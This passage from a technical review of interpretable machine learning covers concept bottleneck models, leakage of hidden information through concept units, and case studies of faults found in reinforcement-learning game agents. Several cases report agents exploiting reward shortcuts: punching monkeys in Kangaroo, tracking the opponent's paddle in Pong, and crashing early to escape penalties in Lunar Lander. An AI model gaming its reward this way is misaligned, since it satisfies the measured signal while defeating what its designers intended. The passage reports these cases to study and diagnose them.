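There is less evidence for agents. Raman and colleagues corrected a random subset of concepts in agents that they had deliberately undertrained. After this, agents with concepts chosen by the researchers' method earned 87% more reward than the best alternative in MiniGrid and 40% more in CartPole, but only 4% more in Pong and 0.5% more in Boxing. Corrections evidently help more when the concept matters to the decision. Balloch overwrote two units in his robot arm's world model, switching "moka pot" off and "pan" on. The moka pots faded from the predicted image and a pan appeared. The predicted scene therefore depends on the named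 units, but the example doesn't test whether the arm would act differently.

### Prism: overwriting and removing concepts in a Go player

In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) applied both tests to an agent that plays Go on a 7×7 board. He trained an ordinary agent, then clustered its internal representations of board positions into 64 groups, which he calls concepts. A second policy learned to choose moves using only the current group's number.

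For the intervention, he replaced the concept in each of 500 board positions with five alternatives in turn, making 2,500 overwrites. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of them. The move was bound to depend on the concept to some extent, because the policy receives no other description of the board, so the rate mainly measures how often two concepts lead to different moves. In the median position, four of the five overwrites changed the move, but in some positions few or none did, perhaps because there were few legal moves.

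For the ablation, Pravetz made the agent play a random legal move whenever a particular concept was active. He ran 500 games per concept against GnuGo, a standard Go program that the intact agent always beat. These four concepts had the largest effects:

| Concept | Win rate after ablation | Loss in percentage points | Share of states where active |
|---|---|---|---|
| C16 | 51.8% | 48.2 | 15.4% |
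| C47 | 90.6% | 9.4 | 33.0% |
| C29 | 90.6% | 9.4 | 6.3% |
| C6 | 92.8% | 7.2 | 4.6% |

C47 was active about twice as often as C16, but removing it reduced the agent's performance only a fifth as much as removing C16 did. How often a concept is active is therefore a poor guide to its importance. An explanation that ranked concepts by how often they were active would put C47 first and understate the importance of C16.

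It is less clear why C16 matters so much. Random moves do more damage at some stages of a game than at others, and C16 may be active at a critical stage. A matched control would randomize 15.4% of moves at similar stages, whether or not C16 was active, but Pravetz reports no such test. His ablation also forces the policy to move at random, whereas a policy that had only lost information about C16 could still choose a sensible default move.

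In another experiment in the same paper, a policy that gave the same output for every board position won 97.2% of its games against GnuGo. Beating GnuGo on this board evidently doesn't require much understanding of the position, so the win rates are weak evidence about how the agent represents the game.

The concepts in Prism are also unnamed groups discovered by clustering. When Pravetz repeated the clustering with different random starting points, many positions moved to different groups. His test design would work equally well on units named "territory" or "threatened stones", but his results are not evidence about named concepts.

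### Null results and Causal Self-Talk

A network may use a concept even if overwriting the concept's unit has no effect, because the same information may reach the decision by another route. Suppose the racing car brakes when either its crash gauge or its "distance to obstacle" unit signals danger. Setting the gauge to zero would change nothing as long as the distance unit still signalled danger, and vice versa. Each test alone would suggest that the unit is irrelevant, and only overwriting both units together would show that the car depends on them.

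An overwrite can also fail because it barely changes what the combining function receives. In an example from *Measuring What Matters*, a network represented each concept by one of two learned lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". The network could not recognise two of the three relevant concepts in the images, so training left the two lists for each of those concepts almost identical, and switching between them had little effect on the prediction. A tester should therefore check how much the overwrite changes the combining function's input before interpreting a null result.

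Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022), tried to remove the redundancy through training. Their agent moves around a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms, each containing a duck. Each duck has a made-up tag, such as "dax" or "kleeg", which the agent can read only from inside the duck's room. When the agent touches the duck with the requested tag, it earns a reward and starts again from the centre. The tags usually stay in place between searches, so remembering them helps.

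The researchers added an output that reports which room the agent believes each tag is in, and they trained it with the true locations. At first this was an ordinary side output, so overwriting it could not affect behaviour. They then fed the report back into the agent as an input at the next step, so that it could affect the agent's actions, but overwriting it still had almost no effect. The agent's memory already contained everything in the report, so training did little to make the agent use the report as well.

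Causal Self-Talk makes the report useful by sometimes resetting the agent's memory. At each step of training, there is a 3% chance that the memory returns to its state at the start of the episode, while the latest report stays. The agent then has to use the report to find the right duck quickly. This version learns from reward. Two others learn from recorded play: one trains the reset agent to choose the same actions as the original agent, and the other trains it to reconstruct the original agent's memory.

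To test the agents, Roy and colleagues inserted a report that placed the requested tag in a randomly chosen room and recorded whether the agent went there next. All three versions followed the inserted report much more often than the agents without this training. When the report was a sentence instead of a set of room labels, the effects were weaker and the memory-reconstruction version didn't work. The agents earned similar rewards on this task with and without the method.

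Before any overwriting, the ordinary side output had matched its agent's movements about as well as the new agents' reports matched theirs, so observation alone would not have shown that only the new agents could act on their reports.

However, the tests of the new agents also reset their memory when inserting a report, so they show only that an agent can act on its report when it has little other information. In normal play, with its memory intact, the agent might still rely mostly on that memory. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that resetting the memory to the start of the episode also requires the report to contain everything relevant to behaviour, which is unrealistic in more complex environments. They suggest resetting to more recent memories instead, so that the agent learns to combine a partial report with what it remembers.

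### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

A person is most likely to want to correct a network when its input is unusual, such as a noisy x-ray that a radiologist can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that corrections can be much less effective on such inputs if the network has a bypass around its named concepts.

Such bypasses exist because they improve accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. With a quarter of the usual bird attributes, a plain bottleneck identified 56.5% of species correctly. A concept embedding model identified 74.4%, slightly more than a standard network without concepts. For each concept, this model computes two lists of numbers from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to how likely the concept is to be present. The lists can carry details of the image that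 no concept covers.

A correction selects one of the two lists, but the numbers in it still come from the image. If the image is noisy, the selected list may be unlike any that the combining function received in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. When they added black and white specks to the test images, the embedding model was much less accurate than on clean images, even after they corrected every concept.

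Plain bottlenecks didn't have this problem. As the researchers corrected more concepts, accuracy on noisy images approached accuracy on clean ones. Once the corrector has overwritten every unit with a fixed value for "present" or "absent", the combining function receives the same numbers for noisy and clean images. By then, however, the corrector has identified every concept for the network.

The researchers propose a minimum standard for corrections on any input. After a correction, the network should be at least as accurate as the best possible predictor that sees only the corrected concepts. Their own model, MixCEM, tries to meet this standard by reducing the influence of the bypass when the network is uncertain. It represents each concept as

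fixed part + (1 − H) × part computed from the image

H measures the uncertainty of the concept prediction, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for a probability of 50%. At a probability of 99%, H is about 0.08, so the image-dependent part keeps 92% of its strength. At 90% it keeps 53%, and at 50% it disappears. Concept predictions tend to be less certain on noisy images, so the bypass weakens when it is most likely to mislead. An additional loss trains the fixed parts to give good predictions by themselves.

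On noisy images, corrected MixCEM networks were up to about 48% more accurate than embedding models, and they met the minimum standard on most datasets. The main exception was CIFAR-10, an image dataset whose concept labels came from another model and contained many errors. When important concepts were missing from the list, corrections didn't always restore the accuracy seen on clean images. The method also needs images that a person can still interpret, because a radiologist can't enter the correct value for a bone spur if the noise hides it from her too.

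## Measurements of extra information hidden in concept units

Suppose a bird classifier's "has wings" unit outputs 0.91 for every photograph of one species and 0.97 for every photograph of another. Both outputs correctly indicate wings. But the next layer can multiply the output by 100 and subtract 94, which gives −3 for the first species and +3 for the second, so the network can tell the two species apart.

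This unit would pass the tests in the previous sections, because it predicts its concept accurately and overwriting it changes the answer. But the network uses the unit for something other than the concept it is named after. Both species have wings, so the bird's wings can't explain why the network classified it as the second species.

Ordinary training does little to prevent this. The usual loss for a yes-or-no concept is −ln p, where p is the probability that the unit gives to the correct label. If the unit read 0.97 for both species, this loss would be 0.030. Splitting the readings raises the average loss by 0.032, to 0.062. If the two species are equally common and nothing else separates them, the split also cuts the species loss from 0.69 to 0.05. This drop is 20 times the rise in the concept loss, so in joint training the concept loss would need a weight λ above 20 to prevent the split.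 Even then, a next layer with larger weights could use a narrower gap between the readings, which would raise the concept loss by less.

### Early demonstrations

Researchers documented leakage within a year of the original study by Koh and colleagues. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained x-ray networks with one of the ten arthritis concepts at a time. They compared each network with a reference model that received the true grade for the same concept.

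When the reference model was given the true grade for one concept, its error in the arthritis score was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained networks using one concept unit had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, so a single unit must have carried much more than its own concept. Networks with independent or sequential training did about as well as the reference model, which suggested that separate training might solve the problem.

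*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that sequential training doesn't keep extra information out of concept units. The network had to decide whether handwritten digits were odd or even from just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true label for both concepts was "no" for every image, and these labels could support only 50% accuracy. The combining function still got 69% right.

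These units were not trained to help with odd and even numbers. But the probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how closely the image resembles a 4, so it preserves some information about the image's shape, which the combining function learned to use.

The concepts don't even need a meaning. In another test, the researchers divided images of 0, 1, 6 and 7 at random boundaries and treated each side of a boundary as a yes-or-no concept. They then predicted odd or even from the true labels or from a network's graded predictions of them:

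| Random concepts | Accuracy with true yes-or-no labels | Accuracy with graded predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 59% |
| 10 | 73% | 83% |
| 100 | 78% | 92% |

Graded values always carried more information than the true labels, but the labels also became informative as their number grew, because many arbitrary facts about an image together nearly identify it. A long list of concepts can therefore support good predictions even if none of them is relevant to the task.

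Leakage also grows when an important concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with a task of predicting whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive. With the true signs of only two numbers, the best possible accuracy is 75%. A jointly trained network with units for just those two signs got more than 90% right because its units also carried information about the third number. Adding an unnamed unit didn't reliably reduce leakage, because that unit often failed to represent the missing concept.

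### How researchers measure leakage

Most recent measures use information theory. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer Y, in bits. The mutual information I(U; Y) is the amount by which knowing the unit's value U reduces that uncertainty. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define the concepts-task leakage score of a unit as

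CTL = max(0, [I(U; Y) − I(C; Y)] / H(Y))

where C is the concept's true value. In the opening example, telling two equally common species apart takes 1 bit. The true label is "yes" for both, so it supplies 0 bits, while the unit's reading supplies the full bit. The score is therefore 1, the maximum. A companion score, interconcept leakage, measures how much more two units reveal about each other than their true concepts do.

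These scores can detect differences that accuracy misses. On a dataset of simple 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two networks, with concept weights λ of 0.1 and 0.01, that both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers supplied the true concept values, the network with λ = 0.1 still answered perfectly, but the one with λ = 0.01 lost 67 percentage points of accuracy because it had relied on differences between readings that the true values don't contain. Across eight datasets and variants, the correlation between CTL and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

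Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear combining function that was too simple for the task increased leakage in 7 of 9, because the concept units then had to perform part of the combining function's computation. This may explain why corrections helped less with a linear combining function in Koh and colleagues' x-ray experiments. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

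But a low leakage score can be misleading. *CBM-Bench* uses CTL as its leakage measure, and *Measuring What Matters* reports CTL scores for four designs. One design scored 0.0017, compared with 0.052 for a plain bottleneck, because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the answer from the image.

CTL can also miss leakage because it subtracts one total from another. If a unit is a poor predictor of its concept, the information it lacks can cancel out the extra information it carries. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) avoids this by measuring I(Y; U | C), which is how much information about the answer the graded units carry beyond their yes-or-no versions.

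Other tests measure only accuracy. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains each network after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The labels then describe the wrong images, so a network that still classifies well must be getting information some other way. The paper's own design, which models how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage. A design that builds its concepts without human labels leaked strongly, because its combining function recovered the answer from graded values.

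### Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega) traces leakage to the concept loss, which doesn't limit what a unit encodes besides its concept. A unit could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss.

They propose a condition that a unit should meet as well:

I(U; X | C) = 0

Here X is the input. Once we know the concept's true value, the unit's reading should give us no further information about the image. For "has wings", the unit's readings must follow the same distribution for every winged bird.

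Their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models use a third loss, weighted by γ, to approach this condition. For a yes-or-no concept, the loss is the squared distance between the unit's raw score and a fixed target, +3 for yes and −3 for no. Probabilities of 0.91 and 0.97 correspond to raw scores of about 2.3 and 3.5, so the loss would pull both towards 3. Training also adds random noise to each score, which hides small differences that remain.

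No useful unit can meet the condition exactly if some images leave the concept in doubt. If a photograph is too blurred to show whether a bird has wings, the unit's distribution for that image would have to match both the one for winged birds and the one for wingless birds. Those two distributions would then be identical, and the unit couldn't distinguish winged birds from wingless ones. In practice, the penalty reduces leakage but also some of the unit's ability to represent uncertainty.

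Almudévar and colleagues left some factors out of the concept list and measured how much the units revealed about them. The table shows the share of uncertainty about these factors that the units removed, beyond what the named concepts explained. It compares a plain bottleneck with a minimal one at the highest γ. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain artificial scenes, and the other three datasets contain photographs.

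| Dataset | Hidden information: plain / minimal | Task accuracy: plain / minimal |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% / 0.0% | 99.9% / 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% / 0.0% | 100% / 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% / 17.6% | 73.8% / 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% / 2.4% | 77.6% / 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% / 0.7% | 91.1% / 88.7% |

The clearest result is on Shapes3D, where the network had to identify an object's shape but its units were trained only on the object's colour and size. The plain bottleneck reached perfect accuracy, which those two concepts alone can't support. Its units also carried information about the object's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task, reducing the uncertainty about it by about a fifth. The minimal version removed this information at every penalty strength.

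Even a small amount of leakage can be enough for perfect accuracy, so a low average leakage score doesn't mean that leakage has little effect on decisions. With the lowest γ on Shapes3D, the hidden information fell to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%. Accuracy dropped to 32% only when a stronger penalty reduced the hidden information to 0.2%.

The method worked much less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10 it removed hardly any of the hidden information, and on birds the improvement was about as large as the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for varied images. Corrections still became more useful on CIFAR-10 and birds, where minimal networks with a low or medium γ gained more than the alternatives when testers corrected only some of the concepts. On AwA2, where leakage was already low, the methods performed almost identically.

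### A different information penalty

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, also penalize information, but in a different way. Their training objective is to maximise

I(Z; U) + I(U; Y) − βI(X; U)

where Z is the layer before the concept units, U now stands for all the concept units together, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The units should be closely tied to the previous layer and informative about the answer, but carry little information about the input.

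The difference from the minimal models is easiest to see for a single unit. Because the network computes U from the input alone, the penalized quantity splits into two parts:

I(X; U) = I(C; U) + I(X; U | C)

The minimal models penalize only the information beyond the concept. Galliamov and colleagues also penalize information about the concept itself, and reward information about the answer, whatever its source.

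Taken literally, this objective would favour the leak in the opening example. Splitting the readings into 0.91 and 0.97 adds 1 bit about the input, for a penalty of 0.5 at the paper's setting of β = 0.5, and 1 bit about the species, for a gain of 1. The actual training losses approximate this objective and include the concept labels, but the labels add only a small penalty for the split.

Galliamov and colleagues tested two versions of the penalty on six families of concept bottleneck and three benchmarks. On the bird benchmark, accuracy rose in every family, by up to 4.7 percentage points. On AwA2, the changes were small and went in both directions. On aPY, a varied set of object photographs, plain bottlenecks with graded concepts gained five to six points, while more elaborate designs gained about one point at most. The penalty also made corrections more effective. On birds, it raised a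 plain jointly trained network's accuracy, averaged over successive corrections, from 54% to about 65%.

The evidence on leakage is weaker. The researchers used the oracle impurity score, which is calculated by training extra networks to predict other concepts from each unit. For the same plain network on birds, this score fell from 4.7 to 2.0. But Parisini and colleagues found that the score stays well above zero for independently trained networks with yes-or-no concepts, whose design prevents leakage. A network of this kind scored 3.8 in Galliamov and colleagues' experiments, not far below the leaky network's 4.7. Almudévar and colleagues found the score more useful, since its rank correlations with their own measure were 0.66 to 0.90.

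The two papers also disagree about what is wrong with ordinary bottlenecks. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the units keep too much information, and that removing the excess should be expected to lower accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. Galliamov and colleagues argue that plain networks "over-compress" and discard useful features, so a better objective can both improve accuracy and reduce leakage.

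Some of Galliamov and colleagues' results make it doubtful that their penalty explains the gains. By their own estimates, the penalized networks carried more information about the input than the plain ones, which is the opposite of what the penalty should produce. Changing β from 0.1 to 0.9 also barely changed accuracy. The penalized networks also add random noise to the concept units, which might account for some of the improvement. Training the same noisy networks with β = 0 would help separate the two effects.

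Their method may well produce more accurate networks that respond better to corrections. But the condition set by Almudévar and colleagues is the more direct target for a designer who wants a unit to carry only its named meaning, although their own method has so far met it only on artificial images.

### Rounding and separate training

A simpler remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it to the combining function. Both 0.91 and 0.97 then become 1, so the difference between the two species disappears. When Parisini and colleagues combined rounding with independent training, both of their leakage scores stayed close to zero.

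Rounding lowers accuracy when the combining function needs information that the concepts don't supply. On birds, Galliamov and colleagues list 65.0% accuracy for a jointly trained network with rounded concepts and 70.8% for one with graded concepts. Rounding also discards uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for "bone spur" both become "yes", although a radiologist would want to know which it was.

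*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tries to keep this uncertainty. Its method runs the network several times with random units switched off, rounds the concepts each time and averages the results. On tasks where the concepts were irrelevant by design, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. On tasks where uncertainty about the concepts mattered, the method recovered some of the accuracy lost to rounding.

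Sequential training does not reward concept units for encoding the answer, but the digit experiment shows that the combining function can still use information they encode by accident. Independent training prevents this too, because the combining function is trained without the units' readings. However, it can greatly reduce accuracy when concepts are missing. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that, with 22 of the 112 bird attributes, an independent bottleneck identified 47.6% of birds correctly, compared with 73.3% for a network with 500 additional unnamed units.

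Neither remedy makes a unit respond to the right part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the "wing pattern" units of both joint and independent networks responded to the whole bird. They caution that their heatmaps may be unreliable for this purpose, but the result fits the earlier concern that a unit can score well on this dataset by recognising the species.

### The argument for allowing some leakage

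Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a network needs other information to be accurate. He calls leakage "benign" if the extra information fills the gaps in the list and stays separate from the part of the network that a correction overwrites.

To encourage this, he added a loss that penalizes errors in the answer when every concept is set to its true value. The network with 500 unnamed units then responded well to corrections, and its named units were almost as accurate as those of the independent bottleneck. For each species, he also compared the five largest weights in the two networks' combining functions. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, compared with 4.5 for two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points. Without the extra loss, 2.0 matched.

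This is good evidence that a network can use its named units in a familiar way while also using other information. It doesn't show how much of a particular decision comes from the named units. The 26-point gain in accuracy must depend on the unnamed ones, and an explanation that lists only named concepts would omit their contribution. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but points out that explanations from a strict bottleneck with missing concepts are partial too.

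His argument also doesn't justify putting extra information in the "has wings" unit. The same number represents both the concept and the extra information, so correcting the concept would erase the rest. With separate unnamed units, a designer can at least see that the network has another source of information, and can remove those units to measure how much it matters.

### How far the problem reaches agents

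These experiments used classifiers, so applying their results to agents with reward types or ESP is an inference. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* reports a related result from a cooking game. Jointly trained agents earned about the same reward as agents whose reward loss could not change their concept units. This suggests that the jointly trained agents gained little from distorting their concepts, but similar reward doesn't rule out leakage.

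Reward types leave little room for hidden codes because the function that combines them is a fixed sum. It can't learn to treat 0.91 and 0.97 as signals for different situations. A difference of 0.06 changes the total by only 0.06. Errors can still change which option is chosen when the totals are close.

The risk is greater for ESP agents because a trained network combines their predictions. ESP's reward loss can't change the GVFs, but the concept units in the digit experiment were protected in the same way, and the combining function still extracted extra information from them.

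For a yes-or-no concept, 0.91 and 0.97 can both count as correct, but a GVF has only one correct value for each state and action, so any hidden information in a single prediction must appear as an error. Lin and colleagues found small average errors in their games. This limits how much information can leak but doesn't rule out leakage, since very little hidden information was enough for perfect accuracy on Shapes3D.

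Even perfectly accurate GVFs could be misleading as a group. As with the random digit concepts, 131 correct predictions about a game might together identify the situation almost uniquely. The combining function could then respond to that situation without relying on what "damage" or "surviving units" mean for winning. Leakage scores for individual units wouldn't detect this, because every unit would have its true value.

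With a simulator, researchers could test directly whether the agent depends on errors in its predictions. They could replace each prediction with the true value, calculated by playing out the agent's policy many times, and check whether the agent still chooses the same actions. If it played worse with the true values, its combining function would have learned to depend on the errors. Rounding the predictions isn't a practical remedy, because an agent may need to know whether a base will lose 40 or 60 points of health.

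## Case studies in which developers found faults

Developers can use named values to look for faults in an agent as well as to explain its choices. Several teams have published faults they found this way, mostly in small games. If a team repairs the suspected cause and the fault disappears, the diagnosis was probably right. But even a long list of successes wouldn't measure how often developers miss faults. Researchers would have to plant known faults in many agents and count how many developers found, which none of these teams did. The teams also chose which examples to publish, usually to demonstrate their own method.

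### Values that cannot be correct

Some errors are obvious from the name alone. If a reward type contains only penalties, its Q-value can't be positive.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found this fault in Lunar Lander. They divided the reward into eight types: a 100-point crash penalty, a 100-point landing bonus, two fuel penalties and four shaping rewards, which guide an agent before it has learned to succeed. The shaping rewards covered the craft's tilt, speed, leg contact and distance from the landing pad. Some penalty types had huge positive Q-values in an agent trained with HRA, a rule that calculates each type's Q-values as if the next action will be the best one for that type alone.

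The researchers traced the error to Adam, a common training algorithm that adapts the size of each weight's updates. Adam produced small positive values early in training, which the learning targets amplified because each target includes the network's own estimate for the next state. HRA's rule probably made this worse. If three actions have an estimated speed penalty of −1 and a fourth has a mistaken +0.5, the rule uses the +0.5. The researchers do not report a fix, such as training with a different algorithm, so their diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed.

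MacGlashan and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem in their own Lunar Lander agents, whose crash values drifted above and below zero once the agents had learned to land. They capped the learning target at zero:

y = min(0, r + γQ(s′, a′))

The researchers also added a loss that penalized positive predictions. The crash values then stayed negative, but the agents didn't learn to land any better. The effect was clearest when the researchers cut the store of past experiences from 1,000,000 to 20,000, and their published comparison uses the smaller store. A cap also keeps predictions within the possible range without making them accurate. If the true value is −20 and the network would otherwise predict +5, a capped prediction of 0 is still off by 20.

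Lin and colleagues' 131-feature Tug of War agent predicted negative numbers of surviving units. They suggest adding a function that replaces negative outputs with zero but don't report trying it.

### Reward types in an actor-critic agent

In the actor-critic agents of MacGlashan and colleagues, a network called the critic estimates the Q-values that train the separate policy network, or actor. To add reward types, the researchers make three changes:

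1. They give the critic one output for each reward type instead of a single output.
2. They train each output on its own type of reward, with the agent's usual learning rule.
3. They add the outputs together before using them to train the actor.

Their base algorithm, soft actor-critic, also rewards the actor for keeping its choices varied, and they treat this bonus as one more reward type. The algorithm uses two critics and trusts the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate. With several reward types, it matters how the algorithm picks the lower estimate. In this invented example, the critics disagree about both types:

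| | Progress | Crash penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| Critic B | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Lower value for each type | 6 | −3 | 3 |

Taking the lower value for each reward type gives a total of 3, which is lower than either critic's estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues instead take every value from the critic with the lower total, here critic B. The type-by-type version performed clearly worse than an undivided agent on their eight tasks.

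### A missing input and a robot that stood still

A predicted value can have a possible sign and still be wrong, and finding such errors requires comparing predictions with the rewards that follow. When MacGlashan and colleagues did this in Lunar Lander, most predictions matched, but the landing value stayed flat after touchdown when it should have risen as the landing reward approached.

The cause was a delay in the simulator, which waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the reward. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value of a reward of 100 rises from about 78 when it is 25 steps away to 100 when it arrives. But the craft is motionless during the wait, so the network's inputs are the same at every step and don't indicate how much of the wait remains.

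*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports a test of adding an input that counts the steps since the craft stopped moving. The researchers trained new predictors with this input on 2,000 recorded flights and tested them on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. The typical error fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation between predicted and actual values rose from 0.521 to 0.996. This strongly confirms that the missing input caused the error. The flights all came from an agent trained without the new input, so the test can't show whether the input would also improve landings.

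To find out which reward types drive an agent's choices, the researchers define a measure called influence. It applies to continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint:

influence of type c = λ‖∇ₐQ(s, a) − ∇ₐQ₋c(s, a)‖

Here ∇ₐ is the slope of the Q-value as the action changes slightly, Q₋c is the total without type c, and λ is a fixed step size. Since the total is a sum, the difference between the two slopes is the slope of type c's own value.

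This measure considers only small changes in the action, so it can miss dangers that arise only from larger ones. Suppose a robot stands near a pit, where a slightly longer step is harmless but a much longer one is fatal. By this measure, the penalty for falling has little influence on the step, even though it is the reason not to take the much longer one.

Influence helped explain why a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course often stood still early in training. The penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the predicted forward progress was close to zero. Random movements are far more likely to make the robot fall than walk, so it had learned to avoid falling before learning that walking is rewarded.

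MacGlashan and colleagues therefore started the weight on the penalty for falling at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1 during training. Over ten runs, the robots made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 training steps. This supports the diagnosis because the repair changed the robots' behaviour as well as their predictions. The agents eventually learned good policies without the change, so the gain was in learning speed.

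### Choices made for unexpected reasons

Juozapaitis and colleagues built an interface that lets a developer step through a recorded episode and compare any two actions by reward type. They were surprised to find that shaping rewards almost entirely determined the choices of the drDQN and drSARSA agents in Lunar Lander. In one example, a drDQN agent near the landing pad fired its main engine instead of doing nothing. The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) for this choice consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, while the crash penalty and landing bonus hardly mattered.

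These agents landed safely, so their behaviour wasn't faulty, but the finding is a warning that they might choose badly if the shaping rewards ever conflicted with a safe landing. A less worrying explanation is that doing nothing now barely changes the risk of a crash if the craft can still fire its engine one step later. Each Q-value is based on the agent acting well after the current step, so the crash penalty is almost the same for both actions. Training with smaller shaping rewards would help to test this, but the researchers report no such experiment. MacGlashan and colleagues, using a different algorithm and measure, also found that shaping rewards for position, tilt and speed kept a large influence throughout training, which they call a possible overreliance.

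The HRA agent learned to crash by toppling over or flying off the screen. The reward difference explanation showed that it preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. A quick crash ends all further penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues attribute the fault to HRA's separate treatment of each reward type. This is well supported, because agents with the other two learning rules learned to land safely in the same task.

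Lin and colleagues used their embedded self-prediction (ESP) agents, which compute Q-values from named predictions, to examine two kinds of mistake. In CartPole, they started with a cart that was close to the right edge of the track and moving towards it. The agent sensibly pushed left, mainly because of the edge. They then mirrored the situation by reversing the sign of every input. The agent should have pushed right, but it pushed left again, towards the nearby edge. The explanation showed that it was giving too much weight to the pole's angle and too little to the left edge.

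The wrong push would have been visible without any explanation, but the named predictions added a likely reason for it. From this, the researchers concluded that the agent needed more training on the left side of the track. They presume it had rarely encountered such situations, but they don't report retraining it.

In Tug of War, the 17-feature agent lost its bottom base to an opponent it hadn't trained against. It had 1,500 minerals, the game's currency, which was enough to defend the base, but bought only one building for the bottom lane. Lin and colleagues compared this choice with buying six buildings there. The agent correctly predicted that the larger purchase would protect the base, but it expected so much damage from a later attack in the top lane that it chose to save its minerals. In another game, an agent lost its top base while concentrating on an attack in the bottom lane.

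The researchers found that the agent had probably never lost to such a bottom-lane attack in training, and they recommend more varied opponents. They again report no retraining. The explanation does not show which part of the agent was at fault. The agent may have predicted too much damage in the top lane, or its combining function may have given accurately predicted damage too much weight. Playing out the position many times in the simulator would show whether the prediction was too high.

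### The Pong shortcut

The clearest example of a confirmed repair comes from Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agents, called SCoBots, play Atari games in three stages:

1. An object detector lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position, size and colour. In most of the experiments, a program read these almost perfectly from the game's memory.
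2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between objects, such as the vertical distance between two paddles or the speed of a ball.
3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these properties and relations. The researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of threshold tests that a person can follow.

In a skiing game, for example, the tree steers right when the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is more than 15 pixels. A formula calculates each relation, so a distance can't carry hidden information the way a learned concept unit can.

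In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The agent played well, but it chose moves with a decision tree that compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The computer opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, and over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of its paddle and the ball was 99.6%. The ball also flickers, which may have made the paddle a more reliable guide.

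To test this, Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent but let it keep playing. Scores fell to the level of random play for both the SCoBots and ordinary deep agents that learn from the screen image. Heatmaps for the ordinary agents had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked reasonable. The failure suggests that these agents had learned the same shortcut, although the unfamiliar image of a screen with a missing paddle may also have contributed.

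The developers fixed this by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining. The new agents scored as well as the old ones in the normal game, so they didn't need the opponent's position. They also played well when the opponent was hidden, because they receive the same information in both versions.

Scores alone would have given a developer no reason to suspect a fault in the original agents. The table gives average scores from three training runs. "Guided" agents had irrelevant concepts removed and, in some games, received extra rewards based on the remaining concepts.

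| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Ordinary deep agents | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |

In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but the unguided agents stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys for points. An extra reward for moving towards the young kangaroo led the agents to complete the level. Anyone watching the game could have noticed the fault, so this case is weaker evidence for the value of named concepts.

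A repair can introduce a new fault, as happened in the skiing game. The game rewards passing between flags only at the end of a run, so agents struggle to learn which moves earned the reward. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the flags, the agent learned to stop between them, so they also had to reward speed. The lower score in Boxing suggests that guidance can also do harm.

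Besides helping with diagnosis, the named relations improved the decision trees' performance in six of nine games. The neural network versions did noticeably worse without them in only one, probably because a network can recalculate the relations from the objects' positions. In every game except Kangaroo, the network versions also coped with a detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. Mazes such as the one in Ms. Pac-Man are harder to describe as a list of objects, and the researchers leave them to future work.

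### Which input caused the expectation

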